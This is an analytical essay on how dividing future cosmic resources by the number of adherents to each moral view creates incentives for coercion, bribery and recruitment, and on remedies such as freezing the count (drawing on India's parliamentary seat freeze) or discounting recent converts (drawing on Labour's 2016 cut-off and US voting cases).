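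Nobody knows how many of the first converts believed what they declared. But the law treated the children of Muslim fathers as Muslims and punished leaving Islam with death, so a man who converted reluctantly, or only to save two dinars, could have grandchildren who sincerely believed.

The fiscal incentives, however, were the reverse of those under headcount weighting. Each Egyptian convert stopped paying the poll tax, so rulers had to choose between gaining Muslims and keeping revenue. Around 750 they reduced the loss of revenue by making converts pay the full land tax. Under headcount weighting, each convert brings in resources, so a government that wanted to gain resources for its own view would have no financial reason to stop seeking converts.

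### The gain from removing rivals

Taxes and threats can also drive people out. When a fixed stock is divided by headcount, a faction's share rises if its rivals die, flee or are no longer counted. If faction A has 40 of 100 adherents, converting ten rivals raises its share to 50 percent, while killing or expelling ten raises it to 44.4 percent (40 of 90).

More generally, let a be the number of adherents a faction already has, N the total and r the number of rivals it converts or removes. Its share of the stock then grows by the following amounts:

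> gain from converting = r / N
>
> gain from removing = (a / N) × r / (N − r)

Removing a few people is worth roughly a/N times as much as converting them. A faction's size therefore has a large effect on how much it gains from violence:

| Adherents out of 100 | Share after converting ten rivals | Share after removing ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 5.6% |
| 40 | 50% | 44.4% |
| 80 | 90% | 88.9% |

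A small faction gains almost nothing by removing rivals, while a dominant one gains nearly as much as it would by converting them. In the contest model, large and small factions gained the same amount from the next convert. Removing rivals benefits large factions more, which is troubling because they usually have more power to use force.

Other groups also benefit from a faction's violence. Suppose 100 people share 100 galaxies equally, and 40 of them follow A. If A removes ten of B's followers, the victims' ten galaxies pass to the remaining 90 people. A gets about 4.4 of them, and everyone else, including B's survivors, gets the other 5.6. A might therefore prefer an ultimatum to expulsion. If it tells ten people to convert or leave, and seven convert while three leave, it ends up with 47 of 97 adherents, or 48.5 percent.

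The gain disappears if the victims' shares stay with the victims, their heirs or a trustee. This is one reason to set the baseline before anyone can carry out expulsions. Without such a rule, even peaceful groups would have to consider how a rival's growth might endanger them, and B's followers might spend resources on weapons instead of argument.

A faction with influence over the officials could remove rivals without violence by having their group struck off the register. Governments already make decisions of this kind. Norway refused grants to Jehovah's Witnesses five times and deregistered them because it objected to their practice of social shunning. The Supreme Court of Norway ruled against the state in *Decisions to deny Jehovah’s Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026).

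Shunning can inflate a group's count because members who expect to lose their friends and family if they leave may stay registered after they stop believing. An enforcer would have good reason to protect people who want to leave. But removing the whole group from the count would take shares from members who want to stay. If the stock of resources is fixed, removal would also reward every rival that had campaigned for it.

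### Whether force can produce belief

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that force is the wrong way to save souls. Prison and fines give people reasons to act differently, but people can't believe something just because believing it would be convenient. A man threatened with prison may go to church and still think the preacher is wrong. If salvation depends on sincere faith, the ruler has brought him no closer to it and has made him a hypocrite.

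Locke's argument works only against a persecutor who wants sincere belief. If galaxies are divided by counting declarations of adherence, a faction needs only signatures, which threats can easily produce. Forced conversion may then gain the faction more galaxies, even though it fails to save souls.

How long the threat must last depends on who owns a convert's share. If Maya signs for A at gunpoint and her share belongs to A from then on, A can stop threatening her. If she keeps control of the share, A has to go on threatening her, because she can return it to B once she is safe. Egypt's death penalty for leaving Islam similarly made conversion hard to reverse, although the law protected a religious community and had nothing to do with headcount weighting.

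If only sincere beliefs were counted, Locke's argument would seem to apply again. The clergyman Jonas Proast disputed that argument in a reply published in 1690. He accepted that force can't implant a belief directly, but thought it could work indirectly. Many people never consider the arguments for another religion because of habit, prejudice or laziness. A moderate penalty might make them listen, and the arguments could then convince them.

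Locke answered at length in later letters. He pointed out that laws against dissent punish people who have thought carefully and still disagree, while leaving alone those who conform without thinking. He also objected that every ruler considers his own religion the true one, so penalties meant to promote the true religion would promote different religions in different countries, most of them false by anyone's standards.

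The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), concluded that Proast had found a serious weakness in Locke's argument. Even if beliefs don't respond to commands, they depend on what people read, hear and pay attention to, which governments can control by force. A ruler who bans one side's books and requires attendance at the other side's sermons may well change minds. Waldron also objected that Locke's argument focuses on the irrationality of persecutors, when the main complaint against persecution is what it does to its victims.

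Waldron seems right about both points, and the Egyptian case supports the first. The tax could bring families into a community where their children heard one religion taught as true. Locke's later objections still matter, because nobody can expect force to favour the truth, but force can still change a population's sincere beliefs. Under headcount weighting, a faction benefits if force spreads its own view, whether or not that view is true.

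AI could make Proast's indirect method more effective if people listened to it. A government could make them listen, without having to punish anyone for their opinions, by fining those who refused to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes a week. Some converts would be sincere, and they would count in full if sincerity were the only test.

Suppose, finally, that a technology could change beliefs directly, for example by altering the brain. Locke relied on the fact that punishment cannot make someone believe something. With this technology, faction A could seize Maya, make her a sincere believer and release her. In Kiener's distinction between physical coercion and coercion through threats, this would be physical coercion, because A acted on Maya's body without giving her a choice. There would be no false declaration to discover, and unlike someone who had signed under threat, she wouldn't want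 to take her share back.

The same technology could let factions buy sincere belief. If C could pay Daniel to undergo a procedure that made him believe in C, he would no longer want to take the money and later direct his galaxy to B. He might have consented freely, and his new belief would be sincere. To identify the problem, an enforcer would have to check how Daniel came to hold the belief as well as whether he holds it.

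## Freezing the count at a fixed date

A freeze fixes shares by the count on one date, and later changes don't affect them. If B's share includes Maya's galaxy on that date, B keeps it even if A later persuades her, pays her or alters her brain. Officials wouldn't have to decide which later conversions were honest, because none would move resources. Whether this ends the race for converts depends on when the date falls, who knows it in advance, and what the freeze fixes.

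### Past, announced and secret dates

If officials announce that they will use a count from five years ago, recruiters can't change it, so new converts add nothing to a view's share of the galaxies. Missionaries may still preach for other reasons.

That is true only while everyone expects the freeze to last. If there is a chance q that someone will reopen the count later, a new convert is worth q × R/N. In Tullock's contest model, two equal factions with ample budgets would each spend qV/4 on recruiting instead of V/4, so a 10 percent chance of reopening would still cut their spending by nine tenths. But real budgets are tiny beside the value of future shares. Two factions with a budget of B each would still spend everything they had as long as:

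> q × V / (4B) > 1

If V is a million times B, this holds until q falls below 4 in a million. Like the other calculations about dates in this section, this one extends the contest model and isn't a published result. Factions that value every galaxy equally would therefore recruit at full strength under almost any freeze a real government could offer. People who also care about their savings would give up sooner.

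A past date also requires a record of what people believed at the time. If officials ask Daniel in 2040 what he believed in 2030, C can pay him to lie, and the officials would need an old register or survey to catch him. Since everyone can look up past counts, each faction will also argue for the year when it was largest.

Announcing a future date avoids the argument over known results, but it concentrates the race just before the count. Since most of an AI conversation's effect fades within a year, a faction would get almost seven times as much persuasion for its money by holding the conversation just before the count instead of ten months earlier. It would therefore save its budget for the last weeks, when listeners have little time to check its claims and rivals have little time to reply. Iceland's Zuists likewise offered their refunds shortly before the annual count, but a late rush there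 affects only one year's fees, whereas a late rush before a freeze would affect the shares permanently.

Announcing the date has some advantages. Observers know when to look for bribes and threats, and people who hold a view but have never registered know when to register.

Officials could instead keep the date secret. Suppose they will copy a running register of adherents in one of the next 24 months, each equally likely, and that converts stay for only a month. Recruiting in any one month then has a 1 in 24 chance of affecting the count, so two equal factions with ample budgets each spend V/96 per month. Over two years, each spends a total of V/4, the same as it would have spent before an announced date.

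Freezing the count changes which methods work best. A convert who drifts away after a month will probably miss the count, while one who stays for two years is certain to be in it. That favours good arguments and friendly congregations over last-minute pressure, but unfortunately it also favours constant threats and communities that nobody can leave.

Learning a secret date would also be extremely valuable. If one faction learns the month and its rival goes on spending V/96 as usual, the informed faction does best by spending about V/11 in that month, which wins it roughly 90 percent of the persuadable people. After subtracting its spending, it keeps about 0.8V, compared with V/4 in a fair contest. If the prize is a million galaxies, the leak is worth more than 500,000 of them, so the faction could offer officials a larger bribe than almost any official has ever had to resist.

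If the register keeps daily records, officials can prevent leaks by waiting until the 24 months are over and then drawing one of the past days at random, in public. Nobody can sell the date before the draw because it hasn't been chosen yet. This wouldn't work for a census that has to visit people and ask them questions.

### Freezing the people or freezing the views

Officials could freeze the list of people who own shares. Everyone on the list would get an equal share, R/N, and nobody born later would be added. The shares of people who die or flee would pass to their heirs or a trustee, so factions would gain nothing by having more children or driving out rivals. But people could still redirect their shares to another faction, so the race to convert them could continue for the rest of their lives, or longer if their heirs inherit the choice.

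To stop the race, officials have to freeze the shares of the views themselves.

| What the freeze fixes | Gain from later converts | Gain from more children | Gain from removing rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, if they keep the view | Yes |
| The list of people | Yes, while people can redirect their shares | No | No, if heirs or trustees keep the shares |
| The shares of views | No | No | None through the count |

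The drawback is that resources stay tied to views people have abandoned. In the 100-person case, suppose 27 of B's 30 adherents later move to A. B's three remaining adherents still have 30 galaxies, while the 77 people who now hold A have 50.

Someone also has to manage B's 30 galaxies. If B's adherents elect the trustees, four people from A could join B, outvote the remaining three and spend everything on A's purposes. Factions would then still want to recruit people, but only to take over the trusts of small views. B could prevent this by letting its trustees choose their own successors, but that would give a few people control that nobody can take away.

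B could also write its purposes into a charter and appoint an AI system to interpret it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals people might make before advanced AI transforms the economy, describes a similar arrangement for settling wagers about moral questions. The parties would agree in advance on a model and the wording of the question, and could require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. Such an arbiter might keep infiltrators from changing B's purposes, but it would also hold B's sincere adherents to the charter if they later decided that the charter was a mistake.

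### India's frozen seats

For fifty years, India has frozen the population count it uses to divide parliamentary seats among its states. Without the freeze, states that grow faster would take seats from states that grow slowly. Sharing resources by number of adherents creates the same underlying problem, although India's case involves seats instead of money, and depends on births and where people live instead of what they believe.

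India's constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to its population, and requires a new division after every ten-yearly census. In 1976 an amendment froze each state's number of seats for 25 years on the basis of the 1971 census, as Chandran explains in *Delimitation and constitutional objective of equitable political representation*. In 2001 another amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. The freeze was meant to let states slow their population growth without losing seats, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Delimitation Bill 2026*.

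India's population has nearly tripled since 1971, and some states have grown much faster than others. The think tank PRS Legislative Research worked out how the current 543 seats would be divided if they followed the 2011 census, and Voice of Sikkim reported the results for several states:

| State | Seats under the freeze | Seats by 2011 population | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | +9 |
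| Bihar | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | −7 |

On these figures, Tamil Nadu has about 36 percent more seats per person than Uttar Pradesh. Hindustan Times' *The population politics behind the 1976 freeze* (2026) notes that southern states argue they shouldn't lose seats for slowing their population growth. It is hard to tell whether the freeze influenced population policy. It removed both the penalty for slow growth and the reward for fast growth, but the northern states kept growing faster.

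In April 2026 the government tried to end the freeze with a bill that would have let parliament choose by ordinary law which census to use. The law minister said the freeze had "served an important policy purpose" but that migration, urbanization and uneven growth had since produced wide disparities, according to The Indian Express' *Women’s quota*. The bill won a majority, 298 to 230, but fell 54 votes short of the two thirds it needed.

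A second bill, the 132nd Amendment, succeeded by keeping the freeze. It would enlarge the Lok Sabha, the lower house, by about half, give every state the same percentage increase, and keep the states' 1971 proportions until 2051. According to The Better India's *Delimitation Bill Passed*, the five southern states would go from 129 seats to 195 in a house of about 816, leaving their share at about 24 percent. The lower house passed the bill by 363 votes to 166 on 1 December 2026. The New Indian Express' *Delimitation Bill* listed the DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, among those reported to have voted for it. The upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65, as Bakshi (2026) reported in *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*. It then still needed ratification by at least half the state assemblies and the president's assent.

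If the states ratify it, a freeze that parliament adopted for 25 years will have lasted 75. States that benefit from an old count have extra votes when parliament decides whether to replace it, and a two-thirds rule makes those votes more powerful. If the states keep growing at different rates, a new count would move more seats the longer the freeze lasts, so the states that benefit from it would lose more by ending it. The April vote was partly a contest between north and south. According to WXXI News' *A bigger Parliament, redrawn districts* (2026), critics of the government's plans also feared that it would draw the new constituency boundaries to favour the ruling party.

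The freeze no longer covers those boundaries. Amendments in 2001 and 2003 let officials redraw them within each state using newer census figures, without changing the states' totals. The 132nd Amendment package does the same with the 2011 census. Hindustan Times' *Delimitation bills passed after marathon Parliament sitting* reports that Mallikarjun Kharge, the opposition leader in the upper house, alleged during the December debate that the government could influence the commission drawing the boundaries by choosing its members.

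Freezing each view's total could leave a similar loophole. If officials fixed the total for A but let its sects divide that total by current membership, the sects would gain by recruiting from one another and from B. A convert from B would raise a sect's share of A's resources even though A's total stayed the same.

India's experience also shows that officials may be able to move a date that looks fixed. The 2001 amendment tied the end of the freeze to a census, which lawmakers would normally have expected in 2031. But the government delayed the 2021 census, and its reference date is now 1 March 2027. The delay brought the end of the freeze forward by about four years. For a count of moral views, a calendar date would be harder to manipulate than "the next census".

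The 132nd Amendment would also freeze an ethnic allocation, keeping the existing rules for seats reserved for Scheduled Tribes, the constitution's category for many indigenous groups, in five northeastern state assemblies until 2051. According to The Sentinel's *No Change in Tribal Reservation for Five Northeast States Till 2051*, Home Minister Amit Shah offered this as an answer to fears that larger assemblies would dilute the tribes' representation. People can't easily join a tribe to gain a seat, so this freeze mainly protects a group from being outnumbered, while a small religion might also want protection from losing members to a rival.

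### What a freeze costs

Once each view's share is frozen, neither bribery nor honest persuasion can move resources. If B's adherents later discover a decisive argument against their view, they can change their minds, but they can't change what happens to B's galaxies. A moral idea that nobody has thought of by the count date gets no share.

In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks who programmed a superintelligent AI with their own values would have asked it for glorious deaths in combat. Freezing their views would have reserved resources for that purpose forever, and anyone who proposes a freeze today has to consider which of our own views might look as bad to our descendants. Freezing only the list of people avoids this problem because each person can act on whatever they learn, but for the same reason, manipulators can still gain by changing people's minds.

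It is also harsh on people born later. If the population grew from 8 billion to 80 billion, at least nine tenths of the people alive would have no share except through gifts or inheritance. (Coherent extrapolated volition likewise starts from people now alive, but their informed wishes could include providing for others.) Reserving an equal share for each later child would be fairer to the child, but it would reward factions for having as many children as possible and raising them never to leave. Freezing each view's share would affect later generations less. Someone born into B after the count could still help decide how to use B's resources, but B would get no more resources however many people joined.

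A freeze at any date also preserves the effects of earlier conversions, however they came about. A freeze based on Egypt's census of 1848 would have given the Copts only about 7 percent of the resources, after centuries in which a poll tax had encouraged Christians to convert. Officials could choose an earlier date to undo the effects of coercion, but only one recent enough for the victims or their known heirs to claim their shares. The year 641, when Arab armies conquered Egypt, would be too early.

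Suppose A expels ten of B's followers in March and officials propose a freeze in June. A count from February would restore the ten people's shares, while a count from May would reward the expulsion. If factions expect a freeze but don't know which date's count it will use, a faction strong enough to expel people has reason to do it early, hoping its new numbers will become the baseline. Officials could weaken that incentive by promising to use the last reliable count from before anyone proposed a freeze. They could also let victims of earlier violence apply to correct their own entries. That would bring back some of the disputes about coercion that the freeze was meant to avoid, but only for cases from before the chosen date.

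### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The learning lost by freezing the count early seems to favour waiting until people understand more. But Forethought argues that waiting can rule out some agreements, because they are possible only while the parties don't know who would do better without one. Similarly, homeowners can insure against lightning only before it strikes.

Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining enough power to take all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would have one. Forethought assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is as good as going from 10 to 100. On that assumption, each country would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal division would give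 each 5,000.

The gains from a deal shrink as the outcome becomes clearer. At even odds, the two countries need only 100 units each to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. If one has a 90 percent chance of winning, the surplus is about 6,000, and at 99 percent it is less than 900. If the odds are even today but everyone knows that tomorrow's news will give one side or the other a 90 percent chance, waiting a day would destroy more than a third of the surplus. Forethought proves more generally that, as long as both sides share the same estimates and update them rationally, delay never increases the expected surplus, even when one side is already ahead.

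Rival factions could make a similar deal about converts. In the contest model, two equal factions that race for the persuadable people keep V/4 each after costs. If they freeze an even split, each gets V/2. Even a faction that can persuade people at half its rival's cost keeps only 4V/9 after a race, so it would do slightly better under the freeze. It would prefer the race only if its rival's costs were more than about 2.4 times its own.

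That calculation assumes that recruiting uses up a large part of the prize. If budgets are tiny compared with V, racing wastes almost nothing, and a faction that values every galaxy equally will reject an even split as soon as it expects to win more than half. The factions most likely to agree are those satisfied with modest resources, because they have the most to fear from ending up with nothing. Resource-hungry factions would have to sign before they knew whose recruiting technology was best.

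Forethought supports early deals partly because the parties choose them and nobody else is worse off. A freeze on views doesn't fully fit that description. B's leaders might sign an agreement that keeps Maya's galaxy with B after she leaves, but Maya herself may never have agreed to it, and people who aren't born yet can't.

The essay's main objection to its own proposal is that people would decide before they were wise enough. They might give up distant resources because they couldn't imagine a use for them, and have no way to earn them back. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously wealthy. Daniel would be in much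 the same position if he registered under C in return for one of the billions of stars in his galaxy.

To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests that people might have to show they understand a deal before making it. Courts, perhaps with AI advisers, could also cancel agreements that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Judges would have to distinguish real misjudgment from the regret of someone who took a gamble and lost.

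Cancelling shares won by deception could restart the race if the rule is poorly designed. Suppose Maya can recover her share from view B by proving that B's recruiters deceived her before the count, and can then give it to any view she likes. Recruiters for view A would have reason to convert B's adherents and coach them to say they were tricked. Returning the share to the view she held before the deception would be safer. Recruiters who converted her later would then gain nothing by helping her complain, unless she had originally held their view.

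Forethought thinks that none of its safeguards is foolproof, but still prefers allowing some early deals to allowing none. It is less sure that anyone could enforce them. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and this rule would seem to cover galaxies that nobody has distributed. Governments could impose a freeze by law, but no court has authority over rival powers, and an enforcer strong enough to control both would itself be worth capturing. Forethought hopes that the two sides could jointly build an AI-controlled enforcer that neither could tamper with. If they succeeded, q might fall far enough to discourage even the most determined recruiters, but a bad freeze would also be much harder to correct.

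### Freezing only part of the resources

A compromise is to divide some of the resources by today's count and the rest by a later count. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 adherents out of 100 today. Decades later, A has 60, B has 25, C has 5, and 10 people hold a new view, D.

| View | Share with no freeze | Share with half frozen | Share with everything frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 50% |
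| B | 25% | 27.5% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Freezing half the allocation guarantees C at least 10 percent of the resources, whatever happens to its membership, and still lets a new idea gain a share. If manipulation would have moved a tenth of all resources to the wrong purposes without the freeze, it would move a twentieth with it.

But a partial freeze may do little to calm the race. If half of V were still open, factions with ample budgets would spend half as much, while factions whose budgets are a millionth of V would still spend everything they had. It limits the harm recruiters can do, but people might receive just as many unwanted messages from AI missionaries.

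The effect of a freeze also depends on which resources it covers. Forethought suggests that powerful countries could first agree about resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and negotiate about the rest later. Nobody could reach another galaxy in that time, so a similar first agreement between people with rival views would cover little beyond the solar system and leave almost all the resources open to competition. Freezing the shares of distant galaxies first would remove most of what the rivals are competing for, but it would also commit most of the future to today's views.

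Officials could give the freeze an expiry date instead of splitting up the resources. Forethought cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources were. Under headcount weighting, however, an expiry date would act as an announced count date, and factions would save their recruiting for the years before it. Forethought has a similar worry about its own proposal, that countries may race for a stronger bargaining position when they know a deal is about to end, and wreck the deal early.

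Forethought also proposes capping what each person can commit, for example at 10 percent of their eventual claim. Maya could then permanently pledge a tenth of her galaxy to B and keep control of the rest. If a recruiter tricked her the week before the count, he would permanently gain only that tenth, and she could redirect the rest once she found out. Later recruiters could still try to win the rest, though, unless the rule also gave less weight to newly adopted views.

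## Giving recent converts less weight

A convert discount gives a person's current view less weight the more recently they adopted it. Unlike a freeze, it eventually lets every lasting conversion move resources, but a sudden one moves very little at first. In a simple version, someone who has held a view for t years counts as this fraction of a full adherent:

> weight = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here e is about 2.718, and T is a number of years that officials choose. The weight starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. If T is 10 years and Maya leaves view B for view A, she counts as 0.2 percent of a full adherent of A after a week, 18 percent after two years, 63 percent after ten and 95 percent after thirty. This formula is one possible version, and the calculations using it are illustrations, not published results.

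### What the discount deters

If officials count adherents on a single date, someone who converts the day before adds almost nothing, so recruiters have to start earlier. How much earlier depends on how quickly converts drift away. If they leave at a constant yearly rate d, a recruiter gains most by winning them this many years before the count:

> T × ln(1 + 1/(dT))

If converts drifted away as quickly as the effect of AI conversations on political opinions faded, d would be about 2.3, and the best time to win them would be five months before the count. Most would have left by then, and the rest would carry little weight. The recruiter would gain only 1.6 percent of what the same conversations would bring on the last day before a count that gave recent converts full weight.

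A congregation that loses 5 percent of its converts a year would do best to recruit eleven years before the count, and its converts would keep 38 percent of the value they would have without the discount. Like a secret count date, the discount therefore penalizes short-lived persuasion much more than lasting membership. It does so however a faction keeps its members, so a faction that uses threats to keep people registered for thirty years gets 95 percent of their shares.

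Officials might instead recompute the shares continually and hand out each year's resources accordingly. Let r be a faction's yearly discount rate, which measures how much less it values resources for each year it has to wait. A permanent convert who brings in one unit a year is worth 1/r without the convert discount, and 1/r − 1/(r + 1/T) with it. The convert discount therefore multiplies a convert's value by:

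> 1 / (1 + rT)

If T is 10 years, a faction with a discount rate of 5 percent still gets two thirds of a convert's full value, and a more patient faction with a rate of 0.1 percent gets 99 percent. Factions that want distant galaxies are presumably patient, so giving recent converts less weight would hardly deter them. T would have to be 180 years to cut a convert's value to a tenth for the 5 percent faction.

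Small budgets weaken the deterrent further, as they do with a freeze that might be reopened. A faction whose budget is a millionth of the prize would still spend all of it unless a convert's weight were below 4 in a million. If T is 10 years, a convert passes that weight after 21 minutes. The discount would therefore change when and how such factions recruit, but not how much they spend.

### Where the rest of a convert's share goes

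Two years after Maya's conversion, A gets 18 percent of her share, and the rule has to assign the other 82 percent to someone. Suppose A and B have 50 adherents each, and A converts ten of B's at a weight of 0.2. The result depends on what happens to the remainder:

| Treatment of the ten converts | A's share | B's share | Held in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Remainder stays with B | 52% | 48% | 0% |
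| Officials drop the remainder and rescale | 56.5% | 43.5% | 0% |
| A trustee holds the remainder | 52% | 40% | 8% |

If the remainder is dropped, A has 52 of the 92 units that still count, or 56.5 percent. Most of A's gain then comes from B's loss. If the ten people had left B for a third view instead, A would still have risen to 54.3 percent without winning anyone. Damaging rivals can therefore still benefit A, and a smear campaign that drove people out of B could be worthwhile.

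If the remainder stays with B, A gains nothing when B's adherents join a third view. Giving the remainder to a trustee also removes A's reward for harming B, but B still loses ten percentage points. Someone also eventually has to decide what the trustee does with the money.

If the old view keeps the remainder of a convert's share, people who change more than once need a record of their earlier views. Suppose Maya grew up in B, spent ten years in A and has now spent two in C. C gets 18 percent of her share, and A and B split the rest in the same proportions as on the day she joined C, so A gets 52 percent and B gets 30. This also protects people who leave a religion and soon return, because their old view never loses much of their share.

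### Why parties, states and companies make newcomers wait

Britain's Labour Party used a cruder discount in 2016, when its leader, Jeremy Corbyn, faced a challenge. On 12 July its executive committee decided that members could vote only if they had belonged for at least six months, which excluded about a quarter of the party. According to the High Court's judgment in *Evangelou v McNicol* (2016), membership had grown from 388,407 in January to about 515,000 in early July, and almost all the newcomers had joined after the Brexit referendum on 23 June.

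The party's general secretary, Iain McNicol, said that six months of membership showed commitment to the party's whole programme, not just to one candidate. He said that some people had joined before the 2015 leadership election only to vote or even to subvert the process, and that the party had struggled to vet so many late applicants. But anyone over 18 on the electoral register, including the excluded members, could still apply to vote as a "registered supporter" for £25. The excluded members' barrister pointed out that these supporters didn't have to show any commitment to participating in the party. If a discount on recent converts had a similar exemption, rich factions could buy full weight for their newest recruits.

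Five newcomers sued, and the High Court ruled that the committee had no power to exclude them. The party's website had said that members could vote in leadership elections. Four days later, in *Christine Evangelou and others v Iain McNicol* (2016), the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling because the party's rules let the committee define the "precise eligibility criteria". The Court of Appeal also refused permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to 11KBW (2016), a barristers' chambers.

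The court ruled on what a contract between members meant and did not decide whether the cut-off was fair, but the judges did discuss why a party might want one. *The Court of Appeal disenfranchises 130,000 Labour members* (Topple, 2016) quotes a passage in which they noted that another of the party's rules reflected a concern with "entryism and packing", meaning that outsiders might join to take the party over. Because the cut-off date had already passed when the committee chose it, organizers could not rush people in beforehand, and people who had joined in good faith could do nothing about it.

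American courts have examined more closely whether such rules are justified. Tennessee required voters to have lived in the state for a year and in their county for three months. James Blumstein, who moved to Nashville in June 1970 to teach law, was refused when he tried to register on 1 July. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), struck down both requirements and said that 30 days was enough time to check for fraud. The Court later accepted a 50-day requirement, according to Chan Robles' *Voter Qualifications*.

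Tennessee had argued that long residence made voters share the community's interests and understand its problems. The court replied that states can't exclude people for "differences of opinion". It added that many longtime residents knew nothing about the issues, while newcomers who hurried to register were probably well informed. Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that the state had to draw a line somewhere. He compared the rule to making children wait until 18 to vote, which also excludes some responsible people.

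Rules about changing parties are a closer parallel to conversion. New York made voters enrol in a party eight to eleven months before the party's primary, to stop "raiding", in which supporters of one party vote in another's primary to influence the result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this deadline in *Rosario v. Rockefeller* (1973), because the voters who sued could have enrolled in time. Later that year, in *Kusper v. Pontikes* (1973), it struck down an Illinois rule that barred people from voting in one party's primary if they had voted in another's during the previous 23 months. Pontikes had voted as a Republican in 1971 and wanted to vote as a Democrat in 1972, and the court objected that the rule would "lock" her into her old affiliation.

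A discount that leaves most of Maya's share with B has a similar effect, and it lasts much longer than 23 months. She could have avoided it only by converting sooner, perhaps before she had heard the argument that convinced her. The comparison is limited because these cases concern constitutional rights, and the voters lost a whole vote while Maya loses part of a share.

Some companies give more weight to long-term shareholders. In France, a share in a listed company can carry two votes once someone has held it for at least two years, and since 2014 this has applied unless shareholders reject it. An earlier version of *Encouraging long-term shareholders* suggests that long-term owners get the extra vote because they do the costly work of monitoring a company, which benefits everyone. In the 2024 version, Belot, Ginglinger and Starks found that investors reacted badly when companies opted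 out of double voting and well when companies newly adopted it.

But the extra votes can entrench the people already in charge. *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting* found that most companies with one vote per share chose to keep that rule, except where the French state owned a stake. The paper's published version found that families were the main adopters of tenure voting among companies selling shares to the public for the first time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Tenure-Based Voting Regimes Affect Minority Shareholders* (2025) recommends expiry dates and protections for minority shareholders to limit entrenchment.

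Old religions with stable memberships would have a similar interest in a convert discount. But the argument about monitoring doesn't help them much, because long-standing adherents, such as Ruth, don't necessarily scrutinize their view.

### Dating a change of mind

Officials can look up when someone bought a share or moved house, but people rarely change their beliefs on a specific date. Maya might doubt B for five years, attend A's meetings for two and then register with A. Only the registration is easy to verify, so officials would probably have to count her time as an adherent of A from that date.

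Giving recent converts less weight would reward people for registering as soon as they felt any sympathy for a view. Factions would also sign up lukewarm supporters years ahead so that their weights could grow. The Labour Party's rules warn against such "paper members", who join only to vote as someone else directs. A faction that paid people to register would have to keep them registered for longer, but it could do this cheaply by promising them part of a future galaxy if they were still registered at the count.

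When the register first opens, officials would have no record of how long anyone had held a view. They could ask people to swear to a date, but the U.S. Supreme Court identified a problem with this in a case about Tennessee's one-year residency requirement. A person willing to lie about living in the state would also lie about having lived there for a year, so the requirement obstructed only residents "who tell the truth". Old baptism records would help some churches prove how long their members had belonged, but utilitarians, who mostly have no membership lists, would have no comparable evidence.

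A simpler rule would count everyone's time as an adherent from the day the register opens. All the original registrants would then have the same weight, which would cancel out when officials rescaled the shares, and only people who switched later would count for less. Recruiters would have a reason to convert people before opening day, much as they would before an announced count date.

People who would face threats or shunning for leaving a religion couldn't safely register a change in public. A confidential register would let their time as converts start counting while they planned their departure. But rivals and journalists couldn't check the entries for fraud, so officials would need independent auditors whom both sides trusted.

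Officials would also have to decide what counts as a new view. If a church splits in two, treating one half as converts would penalize the side that lost the dispute over the name. But if members of both halves keep their original joining dates, A could disguise a mass conversion as a split by founding a "Reformed B" that spends its galaxies on A's purposes. A could also persuade B's leaders to change the doctrine, so that members still registered with B would have their shares serve A without counting as converts.

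### Inherited views and considered ones

The discount is hard to defend if the count is supposed to respect each person's judgment. At 30, Ruth counts for 95 percent of a full adherent of the religion she grew up in. Maya, who changed her mind two years ago after comparing A and B carefully, counts for 18 percent. If the rest of her galaxy stays with B, most of it goes to a purpose she has considered and rejected.

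Starting the clock at 18 would reduce this advantage for young adults. At 20, Ruth would also count for 18 percent, and a trustee could hold the rest of her share because she has no earlier adult view. But by 60 she would count for more than 98 percent without ever having reconsidered her view. If the clock started at birth, an 18-year-old would already count for 83 percent, and factions would have more reason to raise children in their view than to persuade adults.

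The discount could still make the totals more accurate if most conversions resulted from manipulation. Suppose a fair count would credit honest converts to their new view and manipulated ones to their old view. A weight of 18 percent after two years would give the right total only if recruiters had manipulated 82 percent of the people who converted two years earlier. If the rate were lower, the same weight might still be justified as a deterrent, but many honest converts would then count for less because recruiters had manipulated other people.

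In *Yale v. Curvin* (1972), a federal court in Rhode Island quoted a ruling that found no evidence that raiding was more common than "honest" switches of party, and noted that 44 states managed without such restraints on changing parties after an election. Justice Powell, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's New York decision, similarly wrote that people usually change parties because of new candidates or issues, which they often can't foresee eight months ahead. Cheap AI persuasion might make manipulation more common than it was in the 1970s, but nobody has measured how many conversions it causes.

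The discount would also slow moral progress. Imagine opposition to slavery spreads steadily from nobody to everybody over 20 years. On the day the last person is convinced, opponents of slavery would have only 57 percent of the resources, and the other 43 percent would still go to a view that no one held. If that were the count date and the shares were assigned to views, the loss would be permanent.

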